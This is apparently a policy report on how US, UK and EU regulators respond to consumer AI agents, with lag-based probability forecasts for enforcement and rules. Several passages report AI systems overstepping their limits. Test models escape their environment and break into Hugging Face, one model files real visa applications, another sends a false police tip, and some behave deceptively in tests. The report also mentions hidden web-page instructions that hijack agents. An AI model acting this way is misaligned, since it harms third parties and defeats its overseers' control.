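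In each period, the regulator limits scale to the level it would choose itself given what it knows. The firm pays nothing if it stays within the limit and faces a prohibitive penalty if it exceeds it. The limit can rise as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result across all the possibilities for what the firm knows and how strongly it favors risk.

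Intuitively, the regulator only has to worry about a firm that wants to go too fast. If a firm with a greater appetite for risk chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably has a reason society would share. When there are finitely many possible scales, this limit is also the only one among policies with that guarantee that the regulator would not later want to replace with a clearly better policy.

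E-cigarettes suit the model fairly well, because addiction is hard to reverse. A limit on each brand's growth could have slowed Juul between 2017 and 2019 without taking e-cigarettes away from adult smokers. But the FDA's main evidence on teenagers came from an annual survey, which was too infrequent to keep up with Juul's growing popularity. A limit would also do little to stop importers who already ignore the authorization requirement.

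For Autopilot, a strict limit might have delayed the evidence that led to the recall. NHTSA's first investigation covered 43,781 cars, and the recall covered about 46 times as many. With the smaller fleet, a similar number of crashes would have taken far longer to occur. Slower growth can therefore mean slower learning, though that would have been a good trade if the limit also prevented deaths. The model accounts for slower learning, but a real regulator would have to guess how much it could learn at each scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be or who should set them.

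All three approaches depend on a regulator or court responding promptly to evidence of harm. Dickinson's approach relies on enforcement after an injury, early rules need someone to enforce them, and a growth limit is useful only if officials adjust it in time. The approaches differ on how long to wait before writing a rule, but none justifies leaving an existing law unused. The four years the FTC took to bring its first case under the ticket-bot law are therefore harder to defend than the lack of a special rule for robo-advisers.

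## What regulators have done about consumer AI agents since 2025

Nearly two years after consumer AI agents went on sale, no regulator appears to have brought a case over what an agent did for a consumer. The FTC sued one company in August 2025 over how it sold an AI agent. In 2026 the FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but the incidents that made the investigation urgent happened mostly in testing. British regulators have published guidance. US and British officials mostly hold that existing law covers agents, and neither country has a rule specifically for agents.

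### The agents consumers can use

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, to American subscribers who paid $200 a month. The software could click, type and scroll in its own web browser to book a table or order groceries. It returned control to the user for passwords and payment details, and prompted them for approval before placing an order.

Rabbit's R1, a pocket device sold from April 2024, was arguably the first consumer AI agent, since its maker advertised that it could order food and rides. But it worked with only a handful of services. Counting from its release would make every American lag below about nine months longer.

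In July 2025 OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT, and Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. That September, OpenAI began letting Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT.

The best evidence on what people do with agents comes from Perplexity's own data. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang et al., 2025) classified requests to the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser and found that 57 percent were for productivity and workflow or for learning and research. The two largest narrower categories, shopping for goods and coursework, together made up only 22 percent. Several Perplexity employees co-wrote the paper, and people who install a new browser for its agent are probably not typical consumers.

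Early use of AI agents was low. The Information reported that ChatGPT's agent had about 4 million weekly users soon after its launch and fewer than 1 million within a few months, when ChatGPT as a whole had about 800 million. Those figures are a year old, and agents have improved a lot since. No survey appears to show when one in ten adults had used an agent, partly because it is hard to say whether a chatbot that searches several websites counts as an agent.

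*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reported that shopping agents could typically search, compare products and start simple actions once the user confirmed them. As long as people approve each purchase, they can catch many mistakes that might otherwise lead to complaints.

### The Air AI case

On August 25, 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software meant to hold phone conversations with a business's customers in place of human staff. The agency alleged that the company had misled buyers about how much they would earn and whether they could get refunds. Some small businesses lost as much as $250,000.

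The FTC's complaint against Air AI came seven months after Operator's release, but about two years after Air AI began selling. The FTC relied on the general ban on deception and on existing rules about telemarketing and business opportunities, so it needed no new theory about agents. The buyers were businesses, and the main allegations would have been much the same if the product had been a training course. The case therefore shows more about how the FTC treats exaggerated sales pitches than about how it would treat an agent that spent a customer's money badly.

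### Guidance from Singapore and Britain

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access and do, and to require a person's approval at important points. The framework is only loosely comparable to action by a consumer regulator, because it is voluntary and comes from an agency that both promotes and regulates the technology and media industries.

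Britain started earlier, on October 10, 2025, when the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four British regulators coordinate, opened a consultation on the problems raised by agentic AI (AI that can act without direct human prompts). The forum asked mainly what businesses were unsure about, such as who is liable and how data-protection law applies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum opened consultation*.

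*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published alongside a research paper on March 9, 2026, tells firms that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. For example, a retailer whose refund agent ignores its extended returns policy cannot shift responsibility to the software company.

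Firms should also test their agents, have people check the agents' work, and correct problems quickly. If customers might mistake an agent for a person, and knowing the truth could affect their decisions, the firm should tell them it is an AI.

The CMA can itself fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, as Ashurst's *Free agent?* explains. The FTC usually cannot fine first-time offenders.

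Most of the CMA's examples involve agents that work for a business, such as those that run marketing campaigns or answer customers' questions. The example closest to a consumer agent is a comparison service that asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest deals. Its owner would have to disclose any links with suppliers and how much of the market the agent searched.

The employee principle presumably also covers a company whose agent makes purchases for subscribers, but the guidance leaves open what a subscriber could recover if the agent exceeded its instructions. The CMA's research paper lists clear liability for that situation among the safeguards a provider might adopt, which suggests that liability is not yet settled.

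Consumer law is harder to apply when a seller manipulates the agent and its owner never sees the offer. The test in British law is whether a practice would mislead an average consumer and affect a decision to buy. Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, question whether tests designed for human behavior will still be appropriate once agents do the buying. A court could probably extend these tests to agents, since the owner still pays for the result, but none appears to have done so.

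British regulators have given somewhat different impressions of how well existing law works for AI agents. The CMA's research paper calls existing law a strong foundation and rejects "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation". Five weeks later, the forum said in a blog post that the challenges of agentic AI were outpacing existing oversight, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the law is broad enough but regulators still have to work out how to apply it. On October 30, 2026, the four regulators published a joint statement on how existing rules apply to personal AI agents, according to the web page for the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*.

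### The FTC investigation

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Accounts conflict on when the investigation began. The agency told CBS News that it had opened the investigation in the summer, while a senior official told the New York Post that Ferguson had begun it "a few weeks ago" (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*).

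The investigation reportedly predates OpenAI's disclosure in July that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). That is hard to reconcile with "a few weeks ago". In the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, the senior official said Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the matter became more urgent after the attack, which may explain the discrepancy.

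On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a person familiar with the demands, cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each was more than 50 pages long, and the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC also planned to question METR, a nonprofit that both companies had used to investigate incidents.

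On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day and had warned them that it might face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought the agency's focus appeared to support this warning. The evidence for that is thin, because the FTC's spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands. The FTC had apparently not filed a complaint by early December.

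Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major American regulatory action since the reports of rogue agents. But the investigation counts only as notice in this report, like the demand the agency sent OpenAI in 2023.

### Incidents in testing and harm to consumers

The known incidents mostly involved unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The direct victims were the operators of those sites. None of the reports describes a customer whose agent bought the wrong thing or emptied a bank account.

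The FTC's unfairness test requires actual or likely injury to consumers. A break-in at a software platform could meet that test if it exposed people's data, and the FTC has sued companies for failing to take reasonable care of such data. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency could also compare what the companies promised about safeguards with what they did, as it did with Facebook.

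The investigation is relevant to consumer agents because an agent that ignores the limits of a test might also ignore a spending limit. But it is weak evidence of how quickly regulators respond to shoppers' complaints, because the incidents were unusually dramatic and caught the attention of the White House and Congress.

### How Ferguson's position changed

Ferguson dissented in the Rytr case, objecting to punishing a developer for what its customers might do. In January 2025 he used the same argument against part of a staff report on AI partnerships, writing that the country should give the industry space to "realize its full potential". But on September 25, 2026, he told a Reuters event in Austin that companies could not avoid liability by describing agents as if they were people. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan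 sets out this history in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

Ferguson's position has changed less than it seems. In both cases he held whoever directs a tool responsible for the result. Rytr's customers decided what to write, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests. He also still wants to use existing law before Congress passes new law. Walker reports that he has said AI companies are trying to frighten the public into supporting rules that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. The main difference is that damage has now occurred, and he is using the FTC's powers against the leading developers.

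His principle is harder to apply to a consumer agent. A customer who asks for a cheap flight gives the instruction, but the developer decided how the agent would interpret it and when the agent would ask for confirmation. If responsibility follows the instruction, the customer could have to pay for the agent's mistake. Under the British comparison with an employee, responsibility would more likely fall on the firm.

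Records may settle many of these disputes. Ferguson said at the same event that audit trails show what happened. Zweifel-Keegan predicts from this that companies will in practice need logs of who authorized each task, what permissions they gave and what limits applied, though a chairman's remarks are not binding. Such logs would provide the evidence of permission that was missing when aggregators logged in with bank customers' passwords.

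### The White House accord

On September 29, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, but neither deadline concerns refunds or mistaken purchases.

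Walker says the commitments resemble what the companies were already doing. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC could still enforce them, presumably by treating a broken public promise as deception. The agency would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is easier for a promise about their data than for one about a company's internal audits.

In October, a White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately, Curi reported. It is unclear what law would make the mandate binding, so this report does not count it as a specific rule.

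### Bills in Congress

*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt American law clearly covers rogue agents. The federal hacking law, for example, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, which is hard to prove if a developer never meant its agent to leave a test. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on rogue agents. Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

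By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI news publication Transformer, compares them.

| Proposal | Status | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | New regulator, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval required before release of an advanced model |
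| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

All three would let the government block dangerous models. They target the most capable systems and would not address most questions about consumer purchases. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to addressing them, but it would more clearly help a website that an agent attacked than the agent's own user, who may not count as a third party.

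### State action

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defenses, such as that the product did not cause the loss. The law covers all kinds of AI, but it matters for agents because it rules out the defense companies would be most tempted to use when an agent causes harm.

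State attorneys general have taken OpenAI to court, mainly over its chatbot. On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction, alleging inadequate safety measures and citing a news report about tens of thousands of potential security incidents. On October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the chatbot's safety. Florida's request seems to be the closest any state has come to enforcement over agents' conduct.

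States that regulate further may come into conflict with the FTC. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy under which AI developers could be deceiving consumers if they change a model's output to comply with a state law and don't disclose the change, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). Developers could probably avoid that risk by disclosing the change, so the policy would discourage state laws more than block them.

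### The European Union

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to National Law Review's report on the amending law. The delay probably makes little difference to ordinary shopping agents, because the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and judging whether someone qualifies for credit. An agent that orders groceries would normally fall outside it.

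From December 9, 2026, EU member states must apply a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. People will be able to claim compensation for harm caused by defective software without proving that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so someone whose agent booked the wrong holiday would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

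The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law on manipulative design, subscriptions and personalized selling. It had scheduled a proposal for late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which could take years, as it did with the GDPR.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon has done more than any regulator to test what a consumer agent may do. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity in federal court in California because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping on Amazon for users. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and continued after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

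In March 2026 the judge granted a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court soon paused the injunction while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

The dispute closely resembles the one between banks and account aggregators. If Amazon wins, large websites could decide which agents their customers may use, and Amazon has its own shopping software to protect. It also has a reasonable complaint about disguised agents, because a store cannot investigate an agent's mistakes if it cannot tell which orders the agent placed. Requiring agents to identify themselves would address that complaint without letting stores shut out competitors, but the hacking laws behind the suit mostly concern permission to access a computer system. A consumer regulator could weigh shoppers' interests directly, which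 neither company has much reason to do.

### Consumer agents on the milestones

Lags run from January 23, 2025, in the United States and from February 2025, when OpenAI released Operator there, in Britain.

| Milestone | US: sales claims | US: agents' conduct | UK: agents' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | January 2025 | January 2025 | February 2025 |
| Mass use | No reliable date | No reliable date | No reliable date |
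| First notice | August 25, 2025 (7 months) | September 30, 2026 (20 months) | October 10, 2025 (under 8 months) |
| First enforcement | August 25, 2025 (7 months) | None by early December 2026 (more than 22 months) | None by early December 2026 (more than 21 months) |
| Specific rule | None (more than 22 months) | None (more than 22 months) | None (more than 21 months) |
| Standing outcome | Existing law on deception applies | Investigation open; existing law applies | Guidance on existing law |

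Neither conduct column includes an enforcement action, so both enforcement lags are censored. The columns exclude Florida's request for an injunction because it mainly concerns a chatbot, and Amazon's suit because a private company brought it. If Florida's request were counted, the enforcement lag for the United States would be 20 months.

The sales-claims column starts from Operator only for consistency, since Air AI's product was older and sold to businesses. The American notice date is generous in a different way, because it marks the first public inquiry into agents' conduct, but that inquiry became urgent because of what agents did in tests. The FTC does not appear to have issued a public warning yet about agents that shop, book or pay for people.

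## Forecasts for the oversight of AI agents

The FTC will probably not bring a case by the end of 2027 over something a consumer AI agent did. The central estimate is a 15 percent chance that it will. A binding federal rule for such agents has about a 5 percent chance of taking effect by the end of 2028 and a 15 percent chance by the end of 2030. These probabilities, and the others for AI agents below, are this report's own estimates, based on the waits in the combined table and adjusted up or down where agents differ from the earlier cases.

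### The four questions

The terms need to be strict enough that two people reading the same news would agree on the answer. All four questions start on December 5, 2026, and concern AI systems that the public can obtain and that take actions for a person.

1. Will the FTC file a complaint against a named firm, or announce a settlement with one, over what a consumer agent did, by December 31, 2027? At least one charge must rest on something the agent did for a user, such as a purchase, a message or a disclosure of data. Charges about sales claims alone do not count, and neither do demands for information or the behavior of unreleased models in tests.
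2. Will Britain's CMA, or a national consumer authority in an EU country, fine a firm on the same ground by the same date? A fine counts even if the firm appeals. Promises to change do not count, nor do fines from data-protection or financial regulators.
3. Will a binding federal rule written for consumer agents take effect in the United States by December 31, 2028, or by December 31, 2030? A statute or regulation counts if it sets duties specifically for AI that acts for consumers. Guidance, executive orders, voluntary standards and laws on AI in general do not.
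4. If such a rule takes effect by the end of 2030, will it still be in force two years after that? An amended rule passes. A rule fails if a court has struck it down or barred the agency from enforcing it.

The first question excludes the incidents that made the FTC's current investigation urgent, so the answer would still be no even if the agency sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The chance of ending a wait already under way

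By December 5, 2026, consumer agents had been on sale in the United States for 1.87 years with no enforcement over their conduct. A quarter of past technologies met with enforcement within two years, but that figure is no longer much help, because agents have nearly used up the two years. The useful comparison is with the past cases that were also still waiting at 1.87 years. If *S*(*t*) is the share of past cases still waiting at time *t*, the chance of reaching the milestone in the next *d* years is

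(*S*(*t*) − *S*(*t* + *d*)) ÷ *S*(*t*).

For the first question, the deadline falls 2.94 years after first sale. Fifteen of the 20 past cases had no enforcement at 1.87 years, and 13 still had none at 2.94 years. The chance is therefore

(0.75 − 0.65) ÷ 0.75 = 0.13.

The wait ended in that window for two of the 15 cases, e-cigarettes and drones. Magnet sets fall just outside it, at 3.0 years, but might belong inside, because only the year of their first sale is known. Including them would raise the result to 20 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 2 to 40 percent. If the table omits five technologies that went ten years without enforcement, the result drops to 10 percent.

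For the third question, the deadlines fall at 3.94 and 5.94 years. The share of past cases without a specific rule was 0.9474 at 1.87 years, 0.8947 at 3.94 years and 0.7829 at 5.94 years, which gives

(0.9474 − 0.8947) ÷ 0.9474 = 0.056 by the end of 2028, and

(0.9474 − 0.7829) ÷ 0.9474 = 0.174 by the end of 2030.

Only the ride-hailing rule arrived in the shorter window. The drone and magnet rules arrived between the two deadlines.

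### Adjusting for what is different about agents

The table below shows every adjustment in percentage points. The sizes are judgments, although a few can be checked against the earlier cases.

| Reason | FTC case by end of 2027 | Rule by end of 2028 | Rule by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 13 | 6 | 17 |
| Only the FTC, or only federal rules, count | −4 | −3 | −5 |
| Existing powers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
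| Investigation under way | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast adoption | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Public alarm | +3 | +5 | +6 |
| Preference for existing law | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Limits set by courts | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Agency capacity | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Blame shared among user, developer and merchant | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Central estimate | 15 | 5 | 15 |

The starting figures are too high because they count action by any American regulator. The FTC was a main enforcer for seven of the technologies, and it brought first cases on six of them in about 65 years of combined waiting, or roughly 9 percent a year. If state attorneys general counted too, the first estimate would be closer to 30 percent. The combined table also includes three rules that came from states. Without them, no past technology got a rule in the shorter window, and 12 percent of those still without one got one in the longer window.

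Existing powers get no points because regulators had them in nearly every past case, so the starting figure already includes their effect.

The investigation is the main reason to expect a case. Curi's source says it covers potential violations of consumer-protection law, so it is more than a general study of the industry. In the combined table, 15 technologies had drawn a regulator's notice but no enforcement about two months later, as agents have now. Five of them faced enforcement within 15 months of the notice, which is when the first question closes for agents. That suggests a 33 percent chance, 20 percentage points above the starting figure.

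Only 8 of those 20 points seem justified. For the technologies in the combined table, the FTC's first case always came at least 18 months after its first notice, and an 18-month gap this time would put the first complaint in spring 2028. The second Facebook settlement came slightly sooner, 16 months after the agency confirmed its investigation, but Facebook was already bound by an order. The current investigation is also mostly about tests, so a complaint might not mention any agent that consumers use.

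Fast adoption gets little weight in these forecasts because the evidence for it is poor. The number of people using ChatGPT's agent fell in the months after its launch, and no survey shows how many people let an agent pay for things. Public alarm is easier to document, and it matters more for legislation, since all three major proposals in Congress followed this year's incidents. But none of the proposals is mainly about shopping, booking or payments.

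The administration's preference for existing law makes a rule less likely but has little effect on the chance of a case. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson would consider new powers only if product-liability and consumer-protection law prove insufficient. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the administration may also let leading companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards. Hoverboards had a similar voluntary standard, and no federal rule followed it. The administration's preference lowers the forecast for a rule by less for 2030 because a new president takes office in January 2029.

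Courts limit the money the FTC can recover under its general power, but the first question requires only a complaint or settlement. The limits on rulemaking are more serious because the FTC has taken almost six years on average to write a rule under the Magnuson-Moss procedure. At that pace, a rule begun in January 2027 would be finished around the end of 2032. A rule by 2030 would almost certainly need a new statute or a different agency.

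Any agency has a capacity problem when it must read the replies to several demands, each more than 50 pages long, while preparing a case. The FTC also has no deadline.

A case over an AI agent's purchase would be hard to prove if the user or merchant shared the blame. The FTC must show an injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and a company can reply that the user approved the order or that the merchant's page misled the agent. Tesla could similarly argue that its drivers were legally required to watch the road, and NHTSA took more than eight years to get the Autopilot recall. A case would be much easier to prove if the agent spent money without asking anyone.

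### A European fine, and a rule that lasts

There is no table of European regulatory lags on which to base a forecast. No British or EU consumer authority appears to have opened a public case over an agent's conduct, so for a fine to come within 13 months, one would have to open a case, hear the company's defense and set the fine in that time. Data-protection authorities do not count here, but their cases are the nearest guide to the pace. Italy's took 19 months to go from its order against ChatGPT to a fine, and about two years or more with Replika.

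There may be a 15 percent chance that a consumer authority in at least one of the 28 countries opens a case early enough to impose a fine by the deadline. Perhaps a quarter of such cases would end in a fine by then, since many end in promises instead. The overall chance of a fine is therefore about 4 percent, and counting data-protection authorities would roughly double it.

For the fourth question, nine of the ten specific rules in the combined table are old enough to judge, or nearly old enough. Seven of them pass, including the drone rule, which passes narrowly because Congress restored it in the month of its second anniversary. The first magnet rule fails, and the data-access rule will also fail unless the court lifts its bar on enforcement before January 2027.

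The estimate starts from seven out of nine, or 78 percent. Wealthy opponents and a change of president in 2029 would make a rule on agents easier to overturn, which lowers the estimate by 8 points. But a rule that arrives by 2030 would probably be a statute, and courts strike down statutes less readily than agency regulations, which raises it by 5. The result is a 75 percent chance that a federal rule, if one arrives by 2030, survives for two years. The chance of getting such a rule by then is 15 percent, so the chance of both is 11 percent.

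### A narrower reference class

Robo-advisers and driver-assistance software resemble AI agents more closely than magnets or e-cigarettes do, because both act for a person who remains at least partly responsible for the result. They account for three rows of the combined table. First enforcement came after 8.5 years for robo-advisers, 8.2 years for the safety of driver assistance and 5.7 years for its product names. None of these waits ended between 1.87 and 2.94 years, so the starting figure for the first question is zero in this reference class. The starting figure for a rule by the end of 2030 is also zero, because only one of the three has a rule, which came from California after 6.3 years.

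Three cases are too few to justify a forecast of zero. If the true chance of enforcement within the window were 13 percent, all three would still go without it about two-thirds of the time. Account aggregators and ticket bots also acted for their users, and neither drew enforcement within the window. Even with these two added, all five cases would go without enforcement about half the time if the chance were 13 percent.

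A different narrow class suggests a faster response. Regulators took enforcement action within 1.8 years for general chatbots and 1.1 years for AI voices in robocalls, the two most recent technologies in the table. Agents have now gone slightly longer than either without enforcement. They probably resemble the slow class more in terms of responsibility and the fast class more in terms of public attention. Because the two classes would shift the estimates in opposite directions and each has very few cases, the central estimates use all 20 cases.

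### Whether past lags carry over to AI

The most serious objection to these figures is that AI may be changing too fast for the past to be a guide. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes the case for very rapid change. It starts from an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI itself causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

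Lifland and colleagues conclude from this and several extrapolations that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a chance of under 4 percent that an acceleration this large would happen by November. They call their explanation of the error highly preliminary.

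If they are right, agents could soon run most of a household's finances, and a year of sales might produce as much use and harm as several years did for earlier products. The formula can reflect this by counting each remaining year as two, in line with METR's estimate. The starting figure for an FTC case then rises from 13 to 20 percent. The figure for a rule by 2028 rises from 6 to 17 percent, and the figure for a rule by 2030 rises from 17 to 42 percent. If only federal rules count, these rise to 12 and 25 percent instead. After the other adjustments, the estimates are 21 percent for an FTC case, 14 percent for a rule by 2028 and 26 percent for a rule by 2030. These estimates leave out the points for fast adoption to avoid counting it twice.

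In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than capability will. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

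Their argument is about AI's general effects on society, so applying it to regulators is an inference. Applied that way, it implies that the waits in the combined table still hold and that neither adoption nor alarm will shorten them much. Without the percentage points added for adoption and alarm, the forecasts are 11 percent for an FTC case, under 1 percent for a rule by 2028 and 7 percent for a rule by 2030.

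The earlier cases lend each view some support. In the ten cases with a known date for mass use, enforcement came a median of one year after that date, so faster adoption could remove much of the wait for enforcement. ChatGPT reached mass use within four months of its release, and Italy acted in the fourth month. But faster AI does not shorten a public comment period, a required hearing or an appeal. AI might help officials draft rules and read comments, though in several of the slow cases most of the delay came while agencies decided what to propose. Legislatures are less predictable and sometimes act quickly. California and Australia each passed a major technology law within about a week of its introduction.

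The central estimates for an FTC case fall between the two views. Those for rules, where legal procedure takes up more of the wait, are closer to Kapoor and colleagues' view.

| Question | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC case over an agent's conduct by end of 2027 | 3% | 15% | 33% |
| British or EU consumer fine by end of 2027 | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Federal rule by end of 2028 | Under 1% | 5% | 14% |
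| Federal rule by end of 2030 | 7% | 15% | 26% |
| Rule still in force two years later, if there is one | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The low figure for the FTC leaves out every upward adjustment, and the high figure is the unadjusted rate for technologies that a regulator had already noticed. The low and high figures for a federal rule come from the two views of AI's pace. The other ranges are based on judgment.

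Very fast progress could also make the third question less important. Lifland and colleagues want governments to pause or slow frontier development. A law that did so would be far stricter than anything in the combined table, but it would count only if it had terms for consumer agents.

### What forecasting markets expect

There appears to be no open forecasting question about an FTC case over an AI agent's conduct. The closest ones are about whether Congress will regulate AI at all. On Kalshi, an exchange where a contract pays a dollar if an event happens, one question covers any new law that restricts products built on large language models. According to the terms given in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a law could qualify by preventing such products from "performing actions on the web". The question would therefore cover some possible rules on agents, along with many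 other restrictions.

Kalshi's price implied a 17 percent chance in early June 2026 that AI regulation would become law by the end of the year, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* In Solflare's undated listing, Kalshi's price implied a 32 percent chance. Polymarket, a similar exchange, put the chance of an AI safety law before 2027 at 9 percent in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* Only $31 had changed hands in a day on the Kalshi market, so one small bet could have moved the price.

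The June price still allows a rough check of the 5 percent estimate for a rule on consumer agents. If the 17 percent chance over seven months continued at the same rate from December 2026, the chance of a federal AI law by the end of 2028 would be nearly 50 percent. The 5 percent estimate would then mean that about one in ten such laws is written for consumer agents, which is plausible given what the current bills cover. Enthusiasm for these contracts has been misplaced or at least premature before. The 2025 version, Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, traded at one cent, and the one AI-related law that passed that May, on intimate images, did not meet the contract's terms.

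### What should change the estimates

The White House's incident-reporting mandate could eventually give regulators much better evidence, but in its present form it justifies almost no change to these forecasts. The task force behind it calls reporting a national security obligation, but its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force began work in October with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so the details may be clearer by about February 2027.

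Federal agencies have also published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. A probable example is an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website instead of filling in a practice copy of a government form. The agencies define near-misses separately.

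Those terms fit shopping agents badly. The practices exclude incidents caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in a web page. If a fraudulent store tricked an agent into overspending that way, the overspending would not count as a control incident, even though the customer lost money. Developers can also be slow to notice what their systems have done. Anthropic took about two months to detect that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

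State and European reporting rules also have gaps. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

The Autopilot recall came about two and a half years after NHTSA ordered carmakers to report crashes. At that pace, if reporting on AI agents began in early 2027, it would lead to a case in the second half of 2029.

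Reporting could even make enforcement less likely. Hoefer points out that a regulator or plaintiff can learn from a candid report what the company knew and when. To encourage candor, the task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. If the FTC agreed, it might learn more about agents and sue less often.

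The next table shows how much each observation should change the central estimates, in percentage points. The changes overlap, so they should not simply be added.

| Observation | FTC case by end of 2027 | Rule by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding incident reports that cover agents already on sale | +2 | +5 |
| FTC agrees to spare firms that report incidents | −4 | 0 |
| FTC demands records about agents' purchases or messages | +8 | +1 |
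| Thousands of people lose money through one agent | +15 | +10 |
| Survey finds that a tenth of adults let agents book or pay | +3 | +5 |
| FTC settles over test incidents alone | −6 | −1 |
| Congress passes a general AI law with no terms on consumer agents | 0 | −6 |
| No FTC case by the end of June 2027 | −6 | −1 |

A large loss through a single agent would change the forecast most because it would remove much of the doubt about injury and about who was responsible. This happened with AI voices, when officials ordered two companies to stop within weeks of the fake Biden robocalls. But injury did not speed up enforcement across the table as a whole, so the chance of an FTC case by the end of 2027 would still be only about 30 percent.

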